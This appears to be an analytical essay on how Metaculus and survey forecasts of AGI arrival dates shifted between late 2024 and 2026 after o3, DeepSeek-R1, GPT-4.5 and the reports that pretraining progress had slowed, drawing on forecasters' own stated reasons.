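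Benchmark forecasts and AGI dates are only loosely connected. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher FrontierMath forecasts than others did. But Epoch points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Such a person could have raised their FrontierMath forecast by 40 points on 20 December without changing their AGI date.

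Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. People with forecasts that early may have had less room than the average Metaculus user to move them earlier.

### Which group came closer

On FrontierMath, the late group was closer, with a median about 10 points too high, while the early group's was about 30 points too low. Epoch calls the late group's error a slight overreaction. Part of the error may have arisen because respondents started from OpenAI's figures, while Epoch's own tests decided the outcome. If they had started from 18.7%, they would probably have made lower forecasts, which would have been nearer to the actual 40.7%.

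The leaderboard roughly measures overall accuracy. Three members of the AI Futures Project reported both their overall rank and their rank within their own group. Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th among late respondents, Thomas Larsen came 16th and 14th, and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before o3. Late respondents therefore took 14 of the top 16 places and 33 of the top 41. If timing had made no difference, we would expect about 11 and 27. Late respondents seem to have had an advantage, but these few ranks don't show how the rest of the field did, and some people had up to seven more weeks of news of every kind than others.

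One of the two early respondents in the top 16 was Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, who came third. She entered her forecasts on 13 December. In Planned Obsolescence, her review of them, she says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so the talk of a wall evidently hadn't made her pessimistic. Raising all her benchmark forecasts a week later in response to o3 would have improved the one for FrontierMath but made most of the others worse.

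More optimism would have improved only some of the forecasts. The overall median was already too high on SWE-bench Verified, so late respondents who started from 72% may well have been further from the outcome than early ones who started from 55%. The median was too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. Cotra's own revenue forecast was about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

### The weak AGI date at the end of December

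The copies of the weak AGI question show a much earlier date by the end of the month:

| Forecasters | Median date | When the copy was stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | Later, but the count suggests early December or shortly before |
| 1,531 | 30 May 2027 | 22 December 2024 |
| 1,554 | 11 December 2026 | 28 January 2025, but the count suggests late December |
| 1,581 | 14 October 2026 | 30 December 2024 |

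The copy with 1,554 forecasters must be older than its storage date, since Metaculus already showed 1,581 on 30 December. It could be from as early as the weekend after o3 was announced. In that case, the 22 December copy would be a cached page from slightly earlier.

From the first row to the last, the median moved about a year earlier, far more than it usually moves and against its drift toward later dates. That is a strong reaction, given that the question's hardest criterion may be playing an Atari game.

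The later dates in the distribution moved much more than the earlier ones. In the copy with 1,523 forecasters, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive after March 2032. By 30 December, that date had moved almost three years earlier, to May 2029. The lower quartile moved only three months, from December to September 2025. Apparently few people thought weak AGI was about to arrive, but the forecasts now gave a much lower probability to a long wait.

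New forecasters could account for much of the change in the last week of December. Fifty people joined between the copies of 22 and 30 December, as many as would normally join in three or four months. If they were the last fifty to forecast, they held about 48% of the weight. If the existing forecasts gave a 40% chance of weak AGI by 14 October 2026, the newcomers would have needed to give only about 61% to bring the median to that date, even if nobody else changed their forecast.

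New forecasters can't explain the median's earlier drop from October 2027 to May 2027. Only eight people joined between those two copies, and they had about 10% of the weight. To move the median by almost five months on their own, they would all have had to be practically certain that weak AGI would arrive by the end of May 2027. So some earlier forecasters must have revised their dates.

We don't know whether forecasters moved the median before or after o3, because the figure in the 22 December copy of the Metaculus page may be older than the copy. If it dates from before 20 December, almost five months of the twelve-month change had nothing to do with o3, and the full o1 or a delayed reaction to DeepSeek's preview would be more likely causes. If Metaculus updated the page that weekend, o3 may have caused nearly all of the change, much of it within two days. We would need a daily series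 of the median to tell.

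## January 2025 onward: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.5 and the return to later dates

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as o1. DeepSeek explained how it had made the model, which OpenAI had not done for o3. It also published the weights (the model's trained parameters) under a licence that lets anyone use or modify them.

R1 didn't match o3, but in DeepSeek's own tests it solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, slightly more than o1's 79.2%. The method was the bigger news. To make an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took the pretrained version of V3, gave it problems with checkable answers, and used simple rules to reward correct answers in the required format. This training alone raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods, having a second model grade each step and searching through a tree of possible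 steps, but reported that it couldn't get either to work well.

Some outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on such tricks. If a few simple rules were enough, the approach was even easier to copy than it had seemed in November, when R1-Lite-Preview came out.

DeepSeek's paper also contained less noticed evidence about pretraining. Qwen-32B, a smaller base model, scored 47% on AIME after DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly, but 72.6% when trained instead on solutions written by R1. DeepSeek concluded that going much further may still require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning. Someone who believed the slowdown reports could reasonably have taken that as a warning.

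### Cheap models and expensive data centres

Most of the headlines were about money. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Many articles also repeated a training cost of $5.6 million. That figure was for V3, excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, and had been public since December.

Low costs could move an AGI date earlier or later. If AI companies keep their budgets the same, cheaper training gets them more progress. But investors may be less willing to pay for huge data centres if a rival can match the results for much less, and many forecasts of early AGI assumed that spending would keep growing. A close Chinese competitor might also make American companies hurry, though neither the low costs nor the competition is evidence about how far reasoning models can go.

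On 21 January, the day after R1's release, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Six days later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day. The fall is poor evidence of investors' views on AGI, because a shareholder who thinks that AI will need fewer chips has a reason to sell Nvidia but also, if anything, to expect AGI sooner.

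Wiblin recalls two statements by laboratory heads from around the same time. Sam Altman said in January that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is usually more careful, said it was probably three to five years away. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. A forecaster who revised an AGI date at the end of the month had at least five pieces of news to respond to, and most of them weren't about the technical merits of reasoning models.

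### Two dates for early 2025

According to Wiblin, the forecast date for general AI was July 2031 at the start of 2025. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) archived on 22 February 2025, with 1,499 forecasters, shows 4 April 2030, fifteen months earlier. Both figures can be right, because the forecast could have moved in the seven weeks between them.

A blog post from 4 February, *Forecasting AGI*, fills part of the gap. It puts the Metaculus date around the middle of 2030. The previous Metaculus reading, on 22 December, was 1 January 2032, so most of the fall probably happened in January. Across the four readings, the date moved 21 months earlier in two months.

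The same explanation would resolve an apparent contradiction in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Its text gives an even chance of AGI by 2031 as of December 2024, but its graph's caption says the estimate had fallen to five years, or about 2030 for a reader in early 2025. The graph may be a few weeks newer than the text.

The general AI date of 31 July 2032 on a Metaculus page about weak AGI doesn't contradict this. That page was also archived on 22 February, but its forecaster count shows that its content is older than the December copies.

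The upper end of the forecast moved much more than the lower end. In December, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after April 2043, and in the February copy that date was April 2038. The lower quartile moved by only nine and a half months. The weak AGI question had shown the same pattern in late December.

Did existing forecasters change their minds? They needn't have. Sixty-two people joined between the December and February copies, and if they were the last to forecast, they held about 56% of the weight. The December forecasts gave a chance of roughly 40% that general AI would arrive by 4 April 2030. For the median to reach that date, the newcomers only had to put the chance at about 58%:

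$$0.44 \times 40\% + 0.56 \times 58\% \approx 50\%$$

It seems unlikely that nobody else updated after o3 and R1, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The readings also don't show which release mattered most. There are none between the first days of January and 4 February, so the forecast date could have moved earlier steadily after o3 or suddenly after R1. It is also unclear whether the date was still moving earlier in February. If people joined at the average rate for December to August, the question would have reached 1,499 forecasters around 7 February, which is too close to the blog post to tell which reading came first.

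*Forecasting AGI* describes robotics as the criterion most likely to delay the general AI question. R1 had no bearing on robotics, but the forecast date still moved earlier, so many forecasters either expected AI to speed up robotics or weren't considering that criterion. On Manifold, where the question in the post requires intellectual abilities but no robot, traders gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028. That puts the even-odds date more than two years earlier than the Metaculus median.

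### GPT-4.5

Altman confirmed in February that GPT-4.5 was Orion, the model in the slowdown reports, and said it would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought. After OpenAI released it on 27 February, people could read the scores and try the model themselves instead of relying on what unnamed employees had told journalists.

OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.5 knew more, made up fewer facts and was more natural to talk to. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 62.5%, up from 38.2% for GPT-4o. It solved about 37% of the AIME problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model as a step in scaling up pretraining, so these substantial gains were evidence that larger runs still helped, which the slowdown reports could easily be misread as denying.

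OpenAI's own comparison included o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, which solved 87% of the AIME problems. On the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 61% and GPT-4.5 scored 38%. Altman warned users that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers thirty times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o, and said it hadn't decided whether to keep offering them GPT-4.5.

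GPT-4.5 therefore confirmed the most important part of the slowdown story, that a larger pretraining run had become a poor way to improve ability in mathematics and code. It is less clear that this should delay AGI, because reasoning models, the cheaper alternative in the same comparison, were doing well.

We would expect only a small reaction on the general AI question, because forecasters had known about Orion's problems since November. The question does require an average of 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that test knowledge. But *Forecasting AGI* notes that GPT-4o already scored 88.7%, so a model with broader knowledge had only a small gap left to close.

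The readings are too sparse to test this. The last one before GPT-4.5's release is from 22 February at the latest, and the next is from 9 August. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out shortly before GPT-4.5, o3 was publicly released in April, and GPT-5 came out on 7 August. Even with daily readings, the six-week windows used in the bond-market study would overlap almost completely for the three February models.

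The weak AGI question is slightly more informative. Its forecast was 14 October 2026 in the archived Metaculus page from 30 December 2024 and 2 May 2027 in the one from 18 July 2025, so the date moved 200 days later in 200 days. GPT-4.5 may have caused a temporary shift in between, but the net change over the first half of 2025 was no more than drift could produce.

### The date moves back

The later readings for the general AI question come from stored copies and from people who wrote the date down. *What will happen in 2026*, a Manifold market, quotes the figure for 24 December 2025, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026. The forecast date tends to move later as time passes, so the last column shows how far away it was when recorded.

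| When recorded | General AI date | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | Wiblin |
| 4 February 2025 | Mid-2030 | 5.4 | *Forecasting AGI* |
| By 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| 24 December 2025 | May 2033 | 7.4 | *What will happen in 2026* |
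| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | Wiblin |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 | Metaculus |

Wiblin describes a delay of about two and a half years during 2025, but he starts before the low of early 2025 and ends at the latest date in the table. The forecast date moved 43 months, from April 2030 to November 2033. Six weeks after he recorded the episode, it had moved back 14 months earlier.

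This reversal is a useful check on what had moved the forecasts. If high hopes for reasoning models brought the forecast date forward, disappointment with them should push it back. The date did move back, and by January 2026 it was later than it had been before o3.

That last detail might even reflect the slowdown reports. If enthusiasm for the reasoning models had masked a delay caused by the pretraining slowdown, the delay should have reappeared once that enthusiasm faded. If forecasters had kept AGI seven years away, as it was on 22 December 2024, their date in late January 2026 would have been around February 2033. The actual date was nine months later. But in mid-March 2026, the forecast date was about six months earlier than the same calculation gives, so the evidence for a delay depends on which month we choose.

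Disappointment alone doesn't explain the timing very well either. Wiblin places the change of mood in the second half of 2025. But the general AI date had already made 27 months of its 43-month move by 9 August, two days after the release of GPT-5, so the reaction to that model can't explain much of the move. The weak AGI date fits his timing better. Metaculus still had it at 19 April 2027 on 31 August, and over the next two months the forecast moved to a date six months later.

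### Drift and changing forecasters

Part of the delay would have happened without any news. Suppose the February forecasts gave a 10% chance that general AI would arrive by the end of January 2026. When it didn't, the new median would be the old 55th percentile. In the February copy, each percentage point between the median and the upper quartile covers almost four months on average, so a five-point move could delay the median by as much as 19 months. The true figure is probably lower, since percentiles are usually closer together near the median. Even so, this effect could account for a large part of the 43-month delay, because the median can move by more than the time elapsed when forecasters have put so much of their probability on distant decades.

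The people behind the median also changed. The question gained 242 forecasters between the February and August 2025 copies. Anyone who had forecast by February and not returned was therefore among the 1,499 of 1,741 forecasters with the oldest forecasts, and together those people could hold at most 5% of the weight in August. Excited newcomers could have moved the date earlier in January and then stopped forecasting, leaving a calmer group to move it later without anyone having been disappointed.

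### Wiblin's case for disappointment

Wiblin thinks there was real disappointment, for technical reasons. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, would also improve AI at messier work, because earlier fine-tuning to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. But the reasoning models of 2025 got much better at logic and programming and still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this failure to generalise had moved his AGI date later, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

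By January 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were getting better at doing tasks on their own. Wiblin answers that if they succeed, it will be because Anthropic trained them specifically on such tasks. This matters for a forecast because a developer who has to train models on each kind of work separately will take longer to cover all of them.

His second reason is that thinking time is expensive. Increasing it from almost none to a minute per question was affordable, but there aren't enough chips to increase it to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use. Some of the agents with the most impressive results on long software tasks cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human engineer.

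The reinforcement learning itself also turned out to be expensive. Wiblin cites an estimate by Toby Ord that it may use computation only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining did. A rough calculation shows why the penalty is so large. In pretraining, the model gets a correction after every token. In reinforcement learning of the kind used for o1 and R1, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in that verdict is

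$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. On a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens also takes as much compute to generate as a successful one of the same length, and the verdict doesn't show which step went wrong. Developers could increase compute a thousandfold when they were starting from almost nothing, but Wiblin doubts there are enough chips to do it again.

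Wiblin doesn't connect this to the pretraining slowdown, but inefficient reinforcement learning would matter less if larger pretraining runs were still producing big improvements, because developers could go back to them. Someone who gave up on both methods in 2025 should have pushed their AGI date back further than someone who gave up on only one. The reversal therefore can't show that only the reasoning models had mattered.

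### Reasons to doubt it

Wiblin says he isn't very confident in his explanation. Developers have repeatedly scaled up one method until returns diminished and then found another. Pretraining came first, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. If they find another method, the limits of the current one needn't delay AGI much. He also notes that costs fall quickly. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to reach its ARC-AGI-1 result in late 2024, and a year later it matched the result for $11. He uses this example against people who think AI has stalled altogether, but it also weakens the argument that longer thinking time gives only a one-off gain.

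The models of 2025 also did no worse than informed people had expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly accurate on AI research benchmarks and too low on revenue. If forecasters were disappointed, it must have been about something that benchmark scores and revenue don't measure, such as how little most workplaces had changed. Wiblin lists this lack of change among the older worries that people took more seriously in late 2025, along with AI's inability to keep learning on the job.

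In October 2026, Todd (2026) argued in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. He says that pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking had all kept working. If he is right, the pessimism of 2025 was mistaken, but it could still have moved forecasts as much as a correct belief would. By the time he wrote, Metaculus forecasters seemed to have reached a similar view, and their date for general AI was two years earlier than in July.

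Some forecasters moved their dates because they had changed their calculations. The AI Futures Project had published AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's first forecasting model left out that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. According to Wiblin, accounting for this moved the group's forecasts one to two years later. That is about as large as the shifts we are trying to explain, and it didn't depend on any AI model being disappointing.

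The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shows how sensitive such calculations can be. It introduces a simple model for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", based on how many times faster AI makes programming work. In the model, the part of that speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the current speed-up is 2, so the part that grows is 1. If his estimate were 1.5, the growing part would start at half the size and the forecast would be one doubling time later. If it were 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, the forecast would be more than four and a half doubling times later than with 2.

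## The reasons forecasters gave for changing their dates

A median can show that forecasters changed their dates, but not why. Several forecasters explained what they thought had changed their dates, mostly on LessWrong, a forum whose members take a strong interest in AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers.

We can sort forecasters' explanations by the reason given: the pretraining slowdown, the reasoning models, both, the wording of a forecasting question, or something else. The direction of the change needs a separate label, because someone can cite both kinds of news and report no change. We can use the explanations only as examples, because there are too few for meaningful percentages and they come only from people who chose to write one.

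### Four forecasters compare notes

In late 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published a dialogue on LessWrong about when AI would be able to take over remote jobs. In early 2025, after the o3 announcement, they described how their views had changed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them.

| Forecaster | Stated change | Main reasons given |
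|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Substantially earlier | AI agents handled long software tasks sooner than expected |
| Greenblatt | Earlier | Benchmark results, o1 and o3 |
| Erdil | From 40 years away to 30 | AI companies' revenue |
| Kokotajlo | None, still 2027 | Faster progress on agent tasks, slower pretraining |

Of the forecasters, Greenblatt credited the reasoning models most directly. When asked what had changed his forecast, he first cited benchmark results that had come faster than he expected. He then cited o1 and o3, which he took as evidence that reinforcement learning works at scale and "can plausibly scale very far".

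Cotra changed her dates because AI agents were improving on benchmarks faster than she had expected. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started funding benchmarks made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to need two to three years to reach top scores on them, but by early 2025 they seemed on course to do it in one to one and a half. Developers had improved their agents through better base models, reinforcement learning and better software around the model, so we can't tell from her reason which of these caused the faster progress.

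Another commenter disputed the evidence, citing tests of o1 by the British and American AI safety institutes. Both o1 and the older models in the comparison failed all ten attempts at almost every Cybench task that takes people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times come from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary expert would need much longer. The two never settled the disagreement, but Cotra's change didn't depend on Cybench alone.

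She had also expected that by then an AI assistant would be able to book her flights and restaurants, but none was good enough for her to use. If one had been, she wrote, her dates would have been as early as Kokotajlo's. A year later, Wiblin cited much the same problem as a reason forecasts had moved back to later dates. At least one prominent forecaster was therefore already taking this problem into account while the Metaculus medians were moving earlier.

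Erdil moved his date by the most years, from roughly 2063 to 2055, and singled out AI revenue as a reason. In the 2023 dialogue, he had imagined individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year after ten years. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that revenue in the industry was roughly tripling every year, a rate at which OpenAI would reach $30 billion in 2026. Erdil agreed that progress in reasoning had sped up too. But he thought progress on working coherently over long periods and carrying out plans was only on trend, so he didn't cut his estimate of the time remaining by half or more.

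Kokotajlo said the most about the slowdown. Agents had done better in 2024 than he expected, but large new models had come more slowly. There was still no GPT-5, and pretraining was apparently running short of data, which he had thought would happen closer to GPT-6. He counted the slowdown as evidence for a later date, but his median stayed at 2027 because progress on agent tasks made up for it. He didn't say how much of that progress he attributed to reasoning models.

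He did move his date later soon afterwards. When he and his colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025, *Introducing AI 2027* reported that his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had gone from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer. The Metaculus date for general AI had meanwhile moved 21 months earlier in two months. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a median quoted to the nearest year can change after a shift of a few weeks, and drift over those nine months or so would be enough to cause that. Still, he was one of the best-known believers in early AGI, and he evidently didn't react as the Metaculus forecasters did.

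### What "no update" meant

A few days after OpenAI announced o3, LessWrong users asked one another how their AGI dates had changed. Thane Ruthenis, who often writes about AI there, answered that his had barely changed because he had "priced it all in" when rumours about OpenAI's Q* project surfaced in November 2023.

The others weren't convinced. One replied that a rumour is different from a demonstration. By analogy, if a friend's cousin tells you that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, you should still learn something when you see it land heads. Ruthenis said he had been about 95% sure that OpenAI would combine a language model with some form of search, and that the result would easily solve well-defined mathematics problems. Confirmation can add only five percentage points to a 95% belief, compared with twenty for an 80% belief.

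When asked for proof, he could offer only a private message from 1 December 2023, which contained no probabilities. He admitted that nobody had to believe him. His account is coherent, but someone who was surprised by o3 and didn't want to say so could have written the same thing.

Some people with better information were less prepared for o3. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *o3, Oh My* (Zvi, 2024), wrote that he had expected AI to reach o3's level in competitive programming, an estimated rating above 2,700 on the site Codeforces, later than December 2024. This is consistent with Ruthenis's statement that timing had been the one open question for him, but AGI forecasts are mostly about timing.

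"Priced in" also didn't mean that Ruthenis expected AGI soon. In March 2025 he predicted that reinforcement learning would make language models reliable tools for particular tasks but wouldn't generalise far beyond work that is easy to check. He thought AGI would need some further idea, which would probably arrive in the 2030s. In the comments he added that he had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method for thinking productively at any length, but that each seemed to have a limit that only more training could extend. Several readers gave his overall picture a 60% to 80% chance of being right, but didn't say whether he had changed their dates.

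Aidan McLaughlin had already raised this objection in November 2024. He argued that reinforcement learning works best where rewards are clear and frequent, and that most kinds of work don't offer such rewards. He reported that members of OpenAI's reasoning team agreed this was a problem but expected more reinforcement learning to fix it. Forecasters could therefore have discounted o1 and o3 from the start for the reason Wiblin later gave for the disappointment of 2025, and those who did had less to revise in their forecasts.

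Another LessWrong writer concluded from the Metaculus figures soon after o3 that AGI forecasts had hardly responded to o1 or o3. The general AI date seemed to have dropped by a year to mid-2031 when o3 came out, but it had previously moved between 2031 and 2033. The mid-2031 date agrees with Wiblin's figure of July 2031 for the start of the year. A one-year drop would also put the date before o3 near mid-2032, close to the undated reading of 31 July 2032. The writer didn't consider this a great change, though it might have looked like a sharp reaction to someone who had watched the question for only a month.

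### Reasoning models as a reason to build bigger

Most people who moved their dates earlier because of o3 cited its capabilities. An Effective Altruism Forum writer pointed to its 25% on FrontierMath and its programming results, while conceding that there was "certainly potential for groupthink". In Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders wanted someone to try o1 and o3-mini on the previous year's problems, and one called the market's jump to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift". Both examples show people watching the reasoning models, but an AI could win gold in a mathematics contest for school students and still be far from AGI.

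One commenter in the o3 discussion made a different argument, about money. He thought o3 had made it likely that companies would build training systems costing $100 billion to $200 billion and drawing five gigawatts of power. He estimated that the system behind o3 cost perhaps $1.5 billion to $5 billion. If AGI needs more computation than a $30 billion system can provide, he wrote, companies without the larger systems would be stuck for years, so o3 had brought AGI forward by a few years.

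On this argument, o3 matters even if its own method soon reaches a limit, because developers can also use the data centres that investors fund in response to it for pretraining. Good news about reasoning models would then partly offset the bad news about pretraining. Because of interactions like this, there is no unique way to divide the change in forecasts between the two. The argument requires the reader to believe only that investors will find o3 very intelligent, even if the reader doesn't. Stargate's announcement a month later fits the argument, although the companies behind Stargate may have made their plans well before o3.

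Another commenter in the discussion said o3 should have led a forecaster to a later AGI date if they were very confident that o1's approach can't lead to AGI but thought it profitable enough to distract OpenAI from better ideas. The commenter added that this wasn't their own view.

### If pretraining was your reason

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that people who had expected AGI soon because of the scaling laws had a good reason to move their forecasts later after November 2024. It describes the reception of GPT-4.5 and was written while readers were still waiting for GPT-5, which dates it to the summer of 2025. It therefore shows how people later argued about the slowdown, not how they reacted at the time.

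Its author, Noah, starts from a rule of probability. If continued progress from pretraining would have made you expect AGI sooner, the end of that progress has to make you expect it later. He describes the two changes as equal and opposite, like Newton's third law, but that is true only for someone who thought both outcomes equally likely. In general, if $A$ is AGI by 2030 and $E$ is continued progress from pretraining,

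$$P(E)\,[P(A \mid E) - P(A)] = P(\neg E)\,[P(A) - P(A \mid \neg E)]$$

A forecast has to move further when the less likely outcome happens. Take someone who is 90% sure that pretraining will keep working and who gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability is 47%. Learning that pretraining will keep working raises it by 3 points, and learning that it won't lowers it by 27. The exact rule therefore strengthens Noah's complaint, which was about people who had been confident in scaling and who, he felt, had barely changed their forecasts, though he admitted that this was an impression. He also didn't think they should return fully to their views from before the scaling laws, since other methods had turned out better than expected.

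One reader replied that pretraining only has to scale until it produces base models good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into systems that can automate AI research. Those systems could then make the remaining progress. Noah partly accepted this. A plateau would hardly matter if base models were already at or near that level, but it could delay AGI by many years if they were still well short of it. Nobody knew how to measure that threshold, so two people who agreed completely about Orion could react very differently.

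Vladimir Nesov, another reader, questioned whether GPT-4.5 was evidence of a plateau. He said people were comparing it with recent models probably trained with about a third as much computing power, and a threefold increase shouldn't look very impressive. He expected systems in 2028 to 2030 to be 120 to 250 times as powerful as the one he assumed for GPT-4.5. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier for illustration, 3 times the computation cuts a model's error by about 5%, and 120 times cuts it by about 21%. Nesov added that GPT-4.5 hadn't yet been trained to reason, so nobody had seen how well it would work as the basis for a reasoning model.

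His calculation is a reasonable response to the claim that pretraining is finished, but a weaker response to the original reports that OpenAI's own employees were disappointed with Orion, since they presumably knew how much computation it had used.

A third reader sided with Noah. The reader wrote that scaling laws had been the best argument for early AGI in 2020, but that models had since improved partly in ways the laws didn't predict, and nobody had shown that reinforcement learning would scale as reliably. Toby Ord made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum later in 2025. He argued that reinforcement learning scaled poorly and that the growth of pretraining had stalled. Unlike Wiblin, he argued that the two together meant later AGI dates.

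### Todd's combined account

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, combined both kinds of news in one argument in *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article that appeared between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. He wrote that progress in chatbots seemed to slow in 2024, just as a new approach, teaching models to reason through reinforcement learning, started to work.

He thought the 2024 slowdown was only a pause and that models the size of GPT-4.5 were back on trend. He expected developers to have enough data by 2028 for a training run as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been beyond GPT-2. He thought running out would no longer matter much, because reasoning models can generate their own training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. He estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1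 had cost only about $1 million, which left room for a thousandfold increase.

Todd doubted that the slowdown would last, and he also thought the reasoning models had made it unimportant. Someone who held only the first view would have ignored the reports in November, before o3 existed, while someone who held only the second might have pushed their date back in November and brought it forward again in December. Todd wrote after these events, and the earlier view he mentions holding is from 2014, when AGI within five years seemed very unlikely to him. He therefore explains why a person might expect AGI by 2030, but not when, or whether, his own date changed that winter.

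Todd used o3 to explain why the heads of AI companies had become more optimistic. Altman had said in November only that the rate of progress was continuing, and Todd noted that Altman's shift to his confident statement in January coincided exactly with o3. But the shift also coincided with several other things. Altman presumably knew about o3 before the public did, so o3's announcement date is a poor guide to when o3 could have changed his mind.

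The three leaders Todd quoted didn't all change their forecasts in the same way. Hassabis went from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to three to five years in January. Amodei grew more confident but didn't move his date earlier. He said in January that he was more confident than ever that powerful AI would arrive in two to three years, which means 2027 or the start of 2028, but in November he had already been saying 2026 or 2027. A commenter under Todd's article argued that statements by company heads are weak evidence, given their incentives. That is right about their forecasts, and it applies at least as much to their explanations for changing them.

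### Readers of the small print

Some people explained their view of a Metaculus date by pointing to the question's criteria. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* (2025) tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a computer, partly because of the weak AGI question. The writer thought the question was already "resolved in spirit" and that *Montezuma's Revenge* was keeping it open. Someone with this view had little reason to react to Orion or o3.

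An Effective Altruism Forum commenter pointed out that a judge in the Turing test required by the criteria can ask for something that the developer's terms of service forbid, and a chatbot that refuses reveals that it is a machine. The commenter argued that the weak AGI date should be later if forecasters didn't expect this to change within about three years. In a separate discussion on the same forum, two people disagreed about whether Metaculus users forecast the written criteria or the general feel of the question. One of them expected the exact wording to matter quite a bit.

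None of these writers reported changing a date after rereading the criteria. A median could still have changed during these months if many forecasters reread the criteria, or if new users joined without reading them. But comments like these mainly show that some people forecasting on the question had read the criteria carefully and others had not.

### How far to trust the explanations

Most forecasters never give reasons for their forecasts. In February 2026, the page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* had about 1,800 forecasters and 650 comments. Even if each comment came from a different forecaster, almost two thirds of the forecasters had not commented once in more than five years. When Epoch AI reviewed the AI Digest survey, it had written reasons from only a few dozen of the 421 respondents.

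The forecasters who post comments are probably unrepresentative, because someone who moved their date by five years after o3 had more to write about than someone who read about Orion and left their forecast alone. A count of comments would therefore exaggerate how many people moved. It would probably also exaggerate how many moved because of reasoning models, since o3 was more exciting than a delayed model.

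The explanations aren't independent either. Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at Redwood Research and METR, who used AI systems more than she did. When she wondered whether the lack of useful assistants should worry her more, she largely deferred to the people around her, who didn't think it mattered much. Deferring to them may well be sensible, but it means o3 could change one engineer's mind and appear to have changed several people's. If Greenblatt was wrong about how far reinforcement learning would scale, part of Cotra's change was wrong for the same reason.

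A forecaster's stated reason may have little to do with the number they enter, even if the reason is sincere. The survey's median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch found that some respondents had justified their forecasts by saying how hard the benchmark looked, but it wasn't clear to Epoch how they turned that into a number. Similarly, a forecaster who writes "o3" beside a new AGI date may have started from a general feeling that AI progress was speeding up and picked the most famous example afterwards.

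Explanations given later are also less reliable, because what happened next affects which events people remember. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) bases its forecast mainly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, and projects that this length will double about every 170 days. By then a forecaster could follow a single trend that combined every source of progress, without needing a view on pretraining or reinforcement learning. Someone who had switched to this method might also cite the trend to explain why they changed their dates the previous winter, even if something else had prompted the change.

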